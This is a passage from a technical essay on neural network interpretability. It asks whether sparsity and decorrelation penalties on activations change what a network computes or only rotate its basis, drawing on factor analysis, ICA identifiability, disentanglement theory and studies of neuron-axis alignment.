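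A rotation is guaranteed to bring the penalty to zero only at a single layer. If the penalty covers the residual stream at several depths, the same rotation has to diagonalize the covariance matrices at all of them, which is possible only if the matrices share a set of principal components. In real models they don't, which is why SliceGPT needs a separate rotation for each block.

*La RoSA* tests rotations that use principal components as the new axes. With half of the activation entries set to zero, LLaMA3-8B had a perplexity of 7.71 without rotation and 7.22 with a separate rotation for each layer. A single rotation for all layers, computed from their average covariance, gave 7.76, slightly worse than no rotation. A decorrelation penalty on the whole stream could therefore put some pressure on the computation itself, because a rotation alone can't fully satisfy it.

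### L1 depends on the axes, but also on much else

For a vector x with d coordinates, L1 lies between two multiples of the length:

‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖x‖₂.

The lower bound holds because squaring the sum of the absolute values gives the squared length plus nonnegative products. The sum equals the lower bound if only one entry is nonzero, and the upper bound if all the entries have the same absolute value.

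GPT-2 Large's residual stream has d = 1,280 coordinates. A feature vector of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies along an axis and √d, or about 35.8, if it is spread evenly over the coordinates. In a random direction, its L1 norm averages about √(2d/π), or 28.5. Rotating a feature from a random direction onto an axis therefore removes more than 96% of its L1 norm.

Aligning features with the axes reduces the penalty by a smaller factor when many features are active at once. Suppose k orthogonal features are all active with strength 1. If they lie on the axes, the penalty is k. After a random rotation, their sum is a vector of length √k in a random direction, and the penalty is about 28.5√k.

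| Features active at once | L1 on the axes | L1 after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 285 |
| 815 | 815 | 815 |
| 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,021 |

With 815 features active, the L1 penalty no longer favours alignment on average, and with more than that it favours mixtures. The penalty therefore helps to find features only under certain conditions, mainly that the features are rarely active.

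#### Savings without any features

L1 can also fall for reasons unrelated to features. For example, suppose activations consist of Gaussian noise of equal size in all 1,280 coordinates, plus a constant vector that is the same for every input. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) uses a similar model, with one large coordinate and Gaussian noise in all the others. If the constant vector is as long as a typical noise vector and points in a random direction, rotating it onto an axis lowers L1 by 27%. If it is three times as long, L1 falls by 65%. The constant carries no information about the input, and the other 1,279 coordinates contain the same noise as before.

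The unusually large channels in trained models are directions of this general kind. One such direction can account for most of a drop in L1, so a researcher who sees L1 fall by half might wrongly conclude that many features have moved onto the axes. Subtracting the mean activation before computing L1 removes any constant part, but not a large value that appears only on certain tokens.

Rotation can also lower the penalty when activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the activations are Gaussian, with no sparse features, and their principal components have variances 9 and 1. The average L1 norm is 3.57 along axes at 45 degrees to the principal components and 3.19 along the components themselves, so rotating the activations onto the components lowers the penalty by 11%. For Gaussian activations with any set of variances, the principal components give the lowest average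 L1 norm, so minimizing the penalty by rotation gives the same axes as decorrelation.

If the activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, their distribution is isotropic, meaning it is the same in every direction. Every rotation then gives the same average L1, so rotating cannot lower the penalty. Any further reduction has to come from non-Gaussian structure in the activations, which ICA also uses to choose its directions.

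Any single activation vector, even pure noise, can be rotated onto an axis, which reduces its L1 norm to its Euclidean length. With a few hundred vectors in 1,280 dimensions, a rotation can still lower L1 by fitting chance patterns in the sample. Measuring the reduction therefore requires fitting the rotation on one set of inputs and evaluating it on another.

#### Outliers can satisfy a sparsity measure

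*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) reports a related problem with kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that equals 3 for a Gaussian and is higher when a few coordinates dominate. Its method learns rotations that maximize the kurtosis of neuron weights expressed in terms of the model's vocabulary. The search often converged on "glitch tokens", rare tokens whose embeddings received little training and have extreme lengths. These gave high kurtosis without revealing what the neuron does, so the method now excludes known glitch tokens to find meaningful directions instead.

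### How much of the argument holds?

The rotation argument supports the strong claim that when a network can rotate its activations freely, no penalty on them can push it towards computing with more meaningful coordinates. It also supports the weaker claim that a lower penalty isn't by itself evidence of greater interpretability.

A network's rotated minimum is the lowest penalty it can reach by rotating its activations without changing the task loss. Because training can find this rotation, it ultimately minimizes the task loss plus λ times the rotated minimum. The penalty can therefore favour one computation over another only if their rotated minimums differ.

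For L2, the rotated minimum equals the ordinary penalty, because all rotated copies of the network have the same penalty. L2 rewards small activations regardless of the coordinate system. For decorrelation at a single layer, the rotated minimum is zero for every network, so once the network has rotated, the penalty doesn't affect what it computes. The strong claim that these penalties are empty therefore holds for both, if "empty" means that they can't reward a network for separating its features.

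The strong claim fails for L1, because the lowest L1 a layer can reach by rotating depends on what it computes. A layer with a few active features at right angles can reach a very low L1, while a layer of the same size with isotropic Gaussian activations can't lower its L1 at all by rotating. Training with L1 can therefore favor the first kind of computation over the second, even when both are at their best rotation. L1 also gives the space a privileged basis that the architecture didn't. The L1 term that removed superposition from Elhage and colleagues' toy models must have done more than rotate their activations, since rotation alone would have left both superposition and performance unchanged.

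All three penalties can fall substantially without any coordinate becoming easier to understand. L2 can fall because the activations shrink, decorrelation can fall to zero when the coordinates are even mixtures of features, and L1 can fall because one constant direction has moved onto an axis.

Results from language models also suggest that greater sparsity doesn't always bring greater interpretability. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find coordinates that interact sparsely, meaning each direction in one layer affects few directions in the next. They whitened the activations and then rotated them according to how strongly each direction influenced the following layer. They measured sparsity by how many of the weakest interactions they could remove without hurting performance. On GPT-2 Small and a tiny model trained on children's stories,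 the interactions were sparser than those between principal components in some cases, but the features were no more interpretable. The method also found sparser interactions in an image classifier. These results are only indirect evidence about L1 penalties on activations, because they concern the sparsity of interactions between coordinates.

A rotation can still be useful to someone who wants to interpret a network. The survey example became much clearer after a rotation, and a language model might too. But the rotation would then improve only our description of the network, and a researcher could apply it after training without risking any loss in performance.

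### How would one test what training contributed?

A suitable control is to take the unpenalized model, rotate its activations to minimize the same penalty, and compare that with the model trained on the penalty. Let U be the unpenalized model's penalty, U* its rotated minimum, and T the penalty of the trained model. The total reduction splits into two parts:

U − T = (U − U*) + (U* − T).

Rotation can achieve the first part of the reduction, U − U*, without any training on the penalty. Only the second part, U* − T, is evidence that training changed more than the axes. If U is 100, U* is 70 and T is 65, the total reduction is 35%, but 30 of those 35 points come from rotation and only 5 can be attributed to training.

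With decorrelation at a single layer, U* is zero, so no reduction can ever count as an effect of training. With L2, U* equals U and the whole reduction counts as an effect of training, but it has nothing to do with the axes. The control is therefore most informative for L1.

Tools for finding a rotation that lowers an L1 penalty already exist. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) introduces a rotation called "absmin" that directly minimizes the L1 norm. In limited tests on the paper's own problem of finding sparse principal components, absmin explained slightly more of the variance in the data than varimax did, with only 15 steps of the search.

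The search for the best rotation can get stuck at a local optimum, which makes the measured U* too high and overstates the effect of training, so the search is worth repeating from different starting points. A network can also lower L1 by shrinking its activations and enlarging the weights applied to them. Dividing L1 by L2 removes this effect. If the penalty applies to the residual stream at several depths, the control has to use the same rotation at all of them.

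The penalized model is also worth rotating, since training may have stopped before it reached the lowest penalty that rotation can achieve. Comparing this minimum between the two models then shows whether the penalty changed anything that a rotation can't. The models should have similar task loss, because otherwise the penalized one may have become sparser by discarding information.

Another check is to compare the two models' activations with a similarity measure that ignores rotation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* points out that common measures such as CKA do this. Two unpenalized models trained from different random seeds also differ somewhat, so only a similarity lower than theirs would suggest that training changed more than the axes.

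A lower L1 than the rotated baseline wouldn't show that the penalized model's coordinates are more interpretable. People or an automatic test would have to judge the coordinates of both models. If the baseline's coordinates were just as interpretable, the penalty would have improved interpretability no more than a rotation after training could.

#### Has anyone run it?

No published study appears to have run this full control on a network trained with an activation penalty. The closest is an experiment by Park and colleagues, who trained 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe word vectors on English Wikipedia. They applied several rotations from factor analysis to these vectors and compared the results with 3,000-dimensional sparse vectors computed from the same originals.

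An automatic version of a word intrusion test measured interpretability. For each dimension, the test takes the five words with the highest values and adds an intruder, a word with a low value in that dimension. The score is the average distance from the intruder to the five words, divided by the average distance among the five. A higher score means the five words belong together more clearly.

| Word vectors | Skip-gram | GloVe |
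|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Sparse, 3,000 dimensions | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Rotated with varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Rotated with parsimax | 1.596 | 1.261 |

Rotation raised the score, and the sparse vectors scored lower than the originals. One rotated dimension had "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet" as its top words, while a typical original dimension had "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic". These rotations did not change scores on word similarity and analogy tests, because they preserved the angles between the word vectors.

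This is good evidence that a rotation can make coordinates more interpretable without sparsity training. It is an imperfect control because the sparse vectors came from a separate step with ten times as many dimensions, and the rotations minimized criteria other than the sparse method's penalty.

A more recent comparison, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), uses GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Liu and Han collected a million residual stream activations from each model, scaled them to the same length, whitened them and used ICA to choose a rotation. ICA optimized log cosh, a smoothed version of the absolute value, so for heavy-tailed activations the chosen rotation should be close to the one that minimizes L1 on the whitened data.

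Human annotators found readable components in all three models, including ones for word forms, phrase templates and long-range repetition. In a test of identifying concepts from a few components, ICA was competitive with publicly available SAEs and consistently better than principal components. Principal components are just as uncorrelated as ICA components, so this is further evidence that decorrelation is a poor indicator of interpretability.

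ICA and the SAEs both describe activations from a model trained without a sparsity penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how such a penalty would change the model. Whitening also stretches the activation space, and a transformer with RMSNorm can't absorb that stretching into its weights. A matching control would use only the rotation.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* tests whether a single channel carries more information about a target than a random direction does. This can show that a model's existing axes are unusual. But a random direction is a much easier baseline to beat than the best rotation, and beating a random direction wouldn't show that training with a penalty had done more than rotate the activations.

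## When does a penalty pick out meaningful directions anyway?

The lowest L1 a rotation can achieve depends on the activations, so the rotation that achieves it might also put features on the axes. Factor analysts debated the same possibility for much of the twentieth century, asking whether there is any reason to believe in the sparsest rotation if every rotation fits the data equally well.

### Simple structure and varimax

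*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1947 proposal to choose the rotation with the fewest nonzero entries in each row of the factor matrix, a pattern he called simple structure. If the rows are inputs and the columns are coordinates, this amounts to minimizing L0 over rotations. Thurstone complained that the idea had met "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

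Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956 that when the factors are Gaussian, all rotations fit the data equally well, so the data can't be used to choose between them. Thurstone had no proof that the sparsest rotation was unique, and relied on plots of one factor against another. In a convincing plot, most points lie near the origin or along two straight streaks, and the right rotation lines the streaks up with the axes. If the points fill a circle evenly, no choice of axes is convincing.

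Thurstone rotated factors by hand and judged the results by eye. Kaiser later called such graphical methods scientific "nonsense", according to a history of varimax from Psychometrika, and wanted a formula instead. An earlier formula, quartimax, simplified each row of the loadings separately, which often left one general factor with a large loading on every test. Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, simplified the columns instead. Varimax maximizes the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, summed over the factors, so it favours loadings that are either large or close to zero.

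Kaiser's ultimate criterion for a rotation method was whether it finds the same factors when the researcher changes the set of tests, rather than whether it produces simple structure. Kaiser proved that varimax meets this criterion for two pure clusters of tests, but according to the Psychometrika history, the proof doesn't extend to more clusters. The same criterion makes sense for a network. If the best rotation changes with every new sample of text, its axes probably don't represent features.

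### Why Gaussian sources can't be separated

Independent component analysis made it clearer when the choice of rotation is not arbitrary. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented the method as an extension of principal component analysis. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) illustrates it with two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone.

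Comon proved that for independent sources and as many recordings as sources, the weights can be worked out if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. The order and scale of the sources remain arbitrary.

To see what goes wrong with Gaussians, take two independent sources with variance 1. Their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The distribution is therefore isotropic, and even infinite data would contain no trace of the original axes.

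Only Gaussian sources can stay independent when a rotation mixes them. Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, trace Comon's result to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of independent sources are themselves independent, every source that contributes to both sums is Gaussian. So if we rotate the axes so that two non-Gaussian sources each contribute to both coordinates, the coordinates must be dependent, which shows that the rotation is wrong. This still works if one source is Gaussian, because any rotation that mixes it must mix it with a non-Gaussian source.

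Kurtosis gives a practical way to find the right rotation. Sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for the sources. Let k₁ and k₂ be the amounts by which the kurtosis of two independent sources, each with variance 1, exceeds the Gaussian value of 3. For a coordinate at an angle θ to the first source, the excess is

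k₁ cos⁴θ + k₂ sin⁴θ.

A feature that equals 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of 5.1. An even mixture of two such features has an excess kurtosis of only 2.6.

#### Sparse factors are not Gaussian

Rohe and Zeng use this to defend Thurstone. They prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3 if its kurtosis is defined. So looking for sparse factors also means looking for non-Gaussian ones. They also prove that with unlimited data, varimax recovers independent, heavy-tailed factors of equal variance from the principal components, up to order and sign. Anderson and Rubin's theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to sparse factors.

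*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) shows that Varimax's success with limited data depends on the number of data points, the number of factors and the factors' kurtosis.

Rohe and Zeng applied the method to 300,000 New York Times articles, recording which of 102,660 words appeared in each. Plots of the principal components showed Thurstone's streaks lying at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotated them onto the axes. But a few outlying articles dominated 12 of the first 50 components, so Rohe and Zeng had to discard those 12. As with the glitch tokens, heavy tails can come from a few extreme cases as well as from a sparse feature.

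### An impossibility theorem for disentanglement

ICA assumes that the data are a linear mixture of the sources. Disentanglement research usually allows any mixture, because the pixels of an image depend nonlinearly on an object's position and colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that recovering the sources from such mixtures is impossible without further assumptions.

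Let z be a list of at least two independent factors with a continuous distribution. The theorem states that infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution of z unchanged and yet make every coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z. The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
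3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian vector with a matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo the first two steps.

The rotation doesn't change the distribution because the uniform factors have already been converted to independent standard Gaussians. With two factors and a 45-degree rotation, the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is after converting back to uniform, but (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82), so a change in one original factor changes both new ones.

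Any process that generates the data from z can be rewritten to generate the same data from f(z). A learner can't determine from the data alone which version is correct. A representation that separates the factors of z mixes those of f(z), and vice versa.

Comon's theorem still holds because f is generally nonlinear when the factors aren't Gaussian, so someone who knows that the mixture is linear can rule f out. Free rotations are linear too, so the impossibility theorem doesn't prevent a penalty from finding features that a network already stores along separate directions. The theorem does give reason to doubt that a penalty alone would make a network discover the true causes of its data.

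#### The experiment

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to test six existing methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each image as a small cloud of possible latent vectors, draws one at random and reconstructs the image from it.

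The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. No method was consistently best. Settings that scored well on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another only 59% of the time, and 55% if the measure of disentanglement also changed.

One of the methods, DIP-VAE-I, penalizes correlation between coordinates and pushes each coordinate's variance towards 1. Unlike most of the others, it kept its representation uncorrelated, but it was not consistently better at disentanglement. This fits the earlier example of two features with equal variance, where every rotation satisfied the penalty equally well.

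The datasets were simple and mostly synthetic, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other data. But they are a strong reason not to judge a penalty by a single training run.

#### What extra assumptions make possible

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that favours the right solution. Later work identified several assumptions that are enough to pick out that solution.

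*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) builds on methods that use an extra observed variable, such as the time of each observation. If the distribution of the sources changes enough with this variable, one can recover the sources up to simple transformations. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of observations that share some of their factors, like two pictures of the same object from different angles. The set of shared factors must vary across pairs so that, for every factor, the sets from two pairs sometimes overlap in only that factor. Any model of the assumed kind that reproduces the distribution of pairs must then separate the factors.

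*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) proves identifiability without pairs or an extra variable. It assumes that the latent vectors come from a mixture of distributions and that the network uses ReLU or leaky ReLU. Its weakest result determines the latent space only up to an affine transformation, which can include any rotation. The model is then identifiable in a useful sense, but its axes remain arbitrary unless the paper's stronger assumptions also hold.

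### How a VAE fixes its axes by accident

VAEs often separate factors to some degree, even though their idealized objective doesn't depend on the rotation of the latent space. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the encoder's diagonal covariance. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent coordinate but no covariances, so the distribution over latent vectors can stretch only along the axes. This restriction, which designers probably chose for convenience, breaks the rotational symmetry.

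The training objective charges for precision, so a VAE saves by allowing more noise in coordinates that matter less to the reconstruction. Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a decoder that turns two latent coordinates x and y into

(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

Noise in x with variance u adds 50u to the expected squared error, because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50. Noise in y with variance v adds only 3v. With a fixed precision budget, the product uv is constant. If uv = 1, the error is smallest when y has far more noise than x, and that minimum is 2√(50 · 3) ≈ 24.5.

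Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees makes the two coordinates matter almost equally, with coefficients of 30.5 and 22.5. Treating them differently then helps little, and the lowest possible error at this rotation is 52.4. The best axes are about 5 degrees from the original ones and give an error of 23.2. At that angle, the two coordinates change the output in perpendicular directions.

To test this explanation, Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder output a full covariance matrix, which restores the symmetry. On a dataset of simple shapes, the disentanglement score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. On data made by a linear map from two known factors, it fell from 0.99 to 0.71, the same score as an ordinary autoencoder's.

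The form of a VAE's noise therefore gives its latent space a privileged basis. Locally, the axes of this basis are principal components, so they match the true factors only if the factors change the output in perpendicular directions and by different amounts. If two factors change the output by the same amount, the noise does not favour them over mixtures of the two.

### When L1 puts features on the axes

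In a space that the network can rotate freely, L1 works well under favourable conditions. Suppose the features lie at right angles and, whenever one is active, its strength is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean zero. Take a coordinate that mixes the features with squared weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1. If the strengths have variance 1, its average absolute value is proportional to the average of

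√(sum of wⱼ over the active features).

The square root is concave, so spreading the weights over several features can't reduce the total over all coordinates. No rotation therefore has a lower L1 than one feature per axis. If all the features are always active, every rotation has the same L1, as it must for Gaussian data.

A rotation helps the researcher here, and the features don't have to be very sparse. The earlier calculation, in which alignment stopped lowering the L1 penalty at 815 active features out of 1,280, assumed that every active feature had a strength of 1. A feature that is always on at a fixed strength has no heavy tail, so isolating it doesn't lower the penalty. When features are sparse, the result depends less on how their strengths are distributed.

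#### Features that aren't at right angles

Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions from which every data point can be built as a sparse combination. In *Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, Wu and Yu (2015) asked when the true directions are a local minimum of the average L1 norm, meaning that no small change to the directions lowers the norm. They assumed as many directions as dimensions, and Gaussian strengths for the active features. The answer depends on μ, the largest absolute inner product between any two of the true directions when scaled to length 1. The true directions are a local minimum with up to roughly 1/μ² active features per data point, but generally not with more.

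If every pair of directions has the same overlap, *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in l_1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) gives the exact condition

μ√s < (K − s)/(K − 1),

where K is the number of directions and s is the number active at once. With K = 1,000 and s = 10, the directions can be as close as 72 degrees. With s = 100, they have to be at least 85 degrees apart. Strengths that are never negative relax the condition.

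These results assume that the axes can move independently. Factor analysts also allow this and call it oblique rotation. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022), for example, chooses such axes by minimizing an L^p loss that favors sparse loadings. RMSNorm limits a transformer's residual stream to rigid rotations, so its axes have to stay perpendicular.

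Suppose two features are 45 degrees apart and are never active together. If each has strength 1, the best rotation puts one on an axis and spreads the other evenly over both axes. Their total L1 penalty is then 2.41, compared with 2.61 at the worst rotation. Even at this minimum, one coordinate responds to both features.

#### Features that often occur together

L1 can also choose the wrong axes when the features are at right angles and would fit on them perfectly. Let features a and b have strength 1 whenever they are active, and let p be the share of active cases in which both are on. If each feature has its own axis, a single active feature costs 1 and the pair costs 2, so the average is

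(1 − p) · 1 + p · 2 = 1 + p.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns a single feature into (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), with a penalty of 1.41. The pair adds up to (1.41, 0), which has the same penalty, so the average penalty is 1.41 for any value of p.

Above p = 0.41, the penalty is lower for the mixed axes than for the aligned ones. At p = 0.6, it is 12% lower. At angles in between, the penalty is never below the lower of these two values, so the best solution switches abruptly from one feature per axis to an even mixture. One of the mixed coordinates then responds to either feature, and the other shows which feature is on when only one is.

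If a and b were independent, p would exceed 0.41 only if each were active on more than 59% of inputs. Two features that are each active 1% of the time would have p = 0.005. But rare features can still occur together often. For example, features for legal language and formal tone might both be rare in a large collection of text but active on many of the same tokens. Making features sparser doesn't solve this problem unless it also makes them coincide less.

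The Gaussian case avoided the problem because the strengths varied independently and could have either sign, so active pairs pointed in many directions. Here an active pair always produces the same vector, and aligning an axis with that vector lowers its L1 norm. When p = 1, this alignment is arguably correct, since two properties that always occur together at the same strength behave as one feature. At p = 0.6 there are clearly two features, but the penalty still mixes them.

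#### More features than axes

Superposition limits how well any rotation can align features with neurons. For example, if three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and each is active alone with strength 1, the best rotation puts one feature on an axis. That feature then has an L1 penalty of 1 and the other two have penalties of 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37 each, for a total of 3.73. The worst rotation, 15 degrees away, gives a total of 3.86.

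At every rotation, each axis responds to at least two of the three features. For an axis to respond to only one, the other two would both have to lie along the other axis, which they can't do because they are 120 degrees apart.

The penalty also has much less to gain from rotating the axes than it does without superposition:

| Evenly spaced features, active one at a time | Total L1 at best rotation | Total L1 at worst rotation | Largest saving |
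|---|---|---|---|
| 2, at 90 degrees | 2.00 | 2.83 | 29% |
| 3, at 120 degrees | 3.73 | 3.86 | 3% |
| 5, at 72 degrees | 6.31 | 6.39 | 1% |

The last row is the pentagon from the toy models. Its five features are spread around the plane, so the L1 penalty is nearly the same at every orientation and only weakly favors one over another.

The general argument uses the matrix W whose columns are the feature directions. The product WᵀW lists the inner product of every pair, and Elhage and colleagues define superposition as the case in which this product has no inverse. Rotating the space by R replaces W with RW, but

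(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW.

A rotation doesn't change the overlaps between features or the interference they cause. It can still make a representation partially aligned, which Elhage and colleagues define as each feature using only a few coordinates. But in a stream with 1,280 channels and 12,800 features, at most a tenth of the features can each have their own axis.

The feature directions may still be recoverable in principle. Wang and Seigal show that if no source is Gaussian, the data determine all the directions as long as no two lie on the same line, even when there are more sources than dimensions. If one source is Gaussian, almost any set of up to d(d − 1)/2 directions in d dimensions is still identifiable (for d of at least 4), which is 818,560 for a stream of 1,280 channels. But when there are more sources than dimensions, knowing the directions isn't enough to determine how active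 each source is, because many combinations of strengths add up to the same vector. Choosing one requires a further assumption, such as the sparsity that a sparse autoencoder imposes on a larger set of coordinates.

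## Do features line up with neurons where a nonlinearity acts?

An elementwise nonlinearity makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, but a network can still represent features along other directions. A sparsity penalty on the neurons may then be of little use, because it can concentrate each input's activity in fewer neurons without making any of them represent a feature. The penalty makes sense only if features already tend to lie along the neuron axes, or if training can move them there without hurting task performance much.

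A researcher can test whether features line up with neurons by recording a layer's activation vectors h on many inputs, multiplying them all by one random rotation R, and judging how interpretable the entries of Rh are by the same standard as the entries of h. The network still runs on h, so the rotation changes only the researcher's description of the activations. Both descriptions contain the same information, so if the entries of Rh are as interpretable as the neurons, there is nothing special about the neurons. Some studies have run this test, while others report how interpretable neurons are without comparing them to random directions.

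### Two early image studies

Christian Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). Researchers at the time usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for something they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for neurons in a handwritten-digit classifier and in the image classifier AlexNet, then for random directions in the same activation spaces. The images for the random directions also seemed to share meaningful properties. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole rather than in the individual neurons.

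Four years later, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They counted matches with labelled concepts rather than judging images by eye. For each neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared these with regions that people had labelled as objects, parts, materials and other concepts. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the area the two regions covered together. When they rotated the layer's activations at random and repeated the count, the new axes matched far fewer distinct concepts.

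The two results are compatible, because the top few images are a weak test. Suppose features a and b are never active together, their strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a direction responds with 0.8a + 0.6b. Images of a can score up to 8 and images of b only up to 6, so every image in which a exceeds 7.5 ranks above every image of b. Someone who looks at the top eight images will probably see only a and call the direction a clean detector. But if the two features are equally common, 40% of the images that score above 4 show b.

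*Network Dissection* looked further down the ranking and also counted distinct concepts. Bau and colleagues showed that a whole set of random axes covers fewer concepts than the neurons do. Random directions can do badly on this count even if each one looks meaningful, since a few strong features may dominate the top images for many of them. For a penalty on neurons, this result matters, rather than Szegedy and colleagues' finding that a random direction can look interpretable.

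The second test may be biased against rotated axes, though. Bird (2025) points out in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* that earlier methods such as this one considered only positive activations. After ReLU, neurons have no negative activations, but rotated axes generally do, so the test may have missed some of what the rotated axes represent.

### What happens if the activation function prefers other directions?

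Bird tested whether the activation function causes activations to line up with neurons. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits and small photographs. Their activation functions applied tanh along a chosen set of directions, which usually didn't match the ordinary axes.

To find out where the activations lay, Bird swept a cone around the plane spanned by two of the preferred directions and recorded the share of activation vectors inside it at each angle. If activations cluster around the preferred directions, this share should rise each time the cone passes one. In the main example, the layer had 24 neurons and 48 preferred directions, and the cone reached about 26 degrees to either side of its centre.

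Before training, the share of activations near any given direction was very low. After training, the share rose and fell in step with the activation function's preferred directions, and activations did not cluster around the ordinary axes when the function preferred others. The size of the effect varied a lot between planes. In some, the share changed by around 90% of the dataset, while in many it barely changed, so the activations seem to have used only some of the available directions.

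Part of this result follows from symmetry alone. Suppose the preferred directions are a rotated copy of the ordinary axes, so that the activation function is Rᵀtanh(Rh). A network with this function between the weights W₁ and W₂ computes

W₂Rᵀ tanh(RW₁x),

which is an ordinary tanh network with weights RW₁ and W₂Rᵀ. Bird deliberately chose an initialization and an optimizer that treat all rotations alike, and used no normalization or regularization. Training therefore works the same way in both networks, apart from the rotation, and any clusters in one have to appear in the other at the rotated angle. The symmetry doesn't explain why clusters form in the first place. The change from no clusters before training to clear clusters afterwards is the more informative finding.

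The layer Bird measured had no activation function before it, so only the learned weights could have produced the clusters. A tanh just before the layer could have pushed values into corners even if the network had learned nothing, because tanh squashes every value into the range from −1 to 1.

In a second 2025 paper, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird compared networks that differed only in their activation function. Representations tended to break up into discrete clusters when the function had preferred directions and stayed continuous when it commuted with every rotation. Together, the two papers are good evidence that an activation function can cause activations to align with its axes, at least in small autoencoders.

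Alignment of activations is a weaker finding than alignment of features, because activations could gather around an axis on inputs that have nothing recognizable in common. Bird acknowledges that alignment across a whole dataset suggests that neurons represent separate concepts but doesn't prove it. Bird also repeated the sweep on meaningful subsets of the data and found some "grandmother neurons", an old neuroscience term for neurons that each respond to one recognizable thing.

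### Do separately trained networks choose the same axes?

Brown and colleagues rotated a layer before its nonlinearity and retrained the rest of the network. The damage was worse in deeper layers, even when they rotated only one layer at a time. This is little evidence that the neurons represented anything a person would recognize, because such a rotation can destroy information whether or not they did.

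If the data and the nonlinearity together determined which feature belongs on which axis, two networks that start from different random weights should end up with the same neurons in a different order. In their more relevant experiments, Brown and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers and matched each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total covariance. They measured the match for networks of increasing width, up to 32 times the original.

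The match between the two networks' neurons was well short of perfect and stayed nearly constant as the networks grew. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones, so training had made their neurons less alike.

This contradicted earlier work that seemed to imply that wide networks learn the same neurons. Other researchers had found that after reordering the neurons of one wide network to match another, they could average the two sets of weights and lose little accuracy on small images. Brown and colleagues showed that averaging also works better in wider networks without any reordering, and that wider networks lose less accuracy when averaged with a random network. Much of the effect comes from wide networks tolerating noise better.

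When two networks shared the same frozen early layers, the neurons in their remaining layers matched much better, even though those layers started from different random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough for this in ConvNeXt, a convolutional image model, and in vision transformers. So the axes a layer ends up with depend partly on the axes of the layers before it, which in an ordinary training run depend on the random initial weights.

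In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams and colleagues compared the tuning of individual units across vision and audio networks, and across people's visual and auditory cortex. In both brains and networks, units matched better along their own axes than after a rotation. The axes of networks trained on natural images and sounds also partly matched those of sensory cortex. Khosla and colleagues argue that such axes could reduce the wiring a brain needs and help it to generalize.

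Brown and colleagues compared their matches with a perfect match and with untrained networks, while Khosla and colleagues compared theirs with rotated axes. A correlation of 0.4, for example, would look poor against a standard of 1 but good if rotated axes reached only 0.2. So trained networks can have axes that are clearly better than random without sharing the same set. This is mildly encouraging for a penalty on neurons, which needs only some good axes. But a researcher who has labelled the neurons of one model can't expect to reuse the labels on another.

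### Circuits in language models

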